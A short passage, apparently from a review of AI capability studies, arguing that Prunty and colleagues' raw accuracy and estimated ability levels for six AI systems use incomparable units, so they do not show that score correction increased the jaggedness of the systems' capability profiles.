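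None of the four studies reports the jaggedness of the same AI models before and after correction. Prunty and colleagues come closest, because they give raw accuracy and estimated levels for the same six systems. Raw accuracy ranges from 45.8% to 65.2%, and the average levels range from 0.29 to 5.59. Percentages and logarithmic levels aren't comparable units, so although the profile looks much more uneven after the analysis, this doesn't show that correcting the scores increased jaggedness. A proper comparison would express both sets of scores in human standard deviations, which would require people to answer the same questions.
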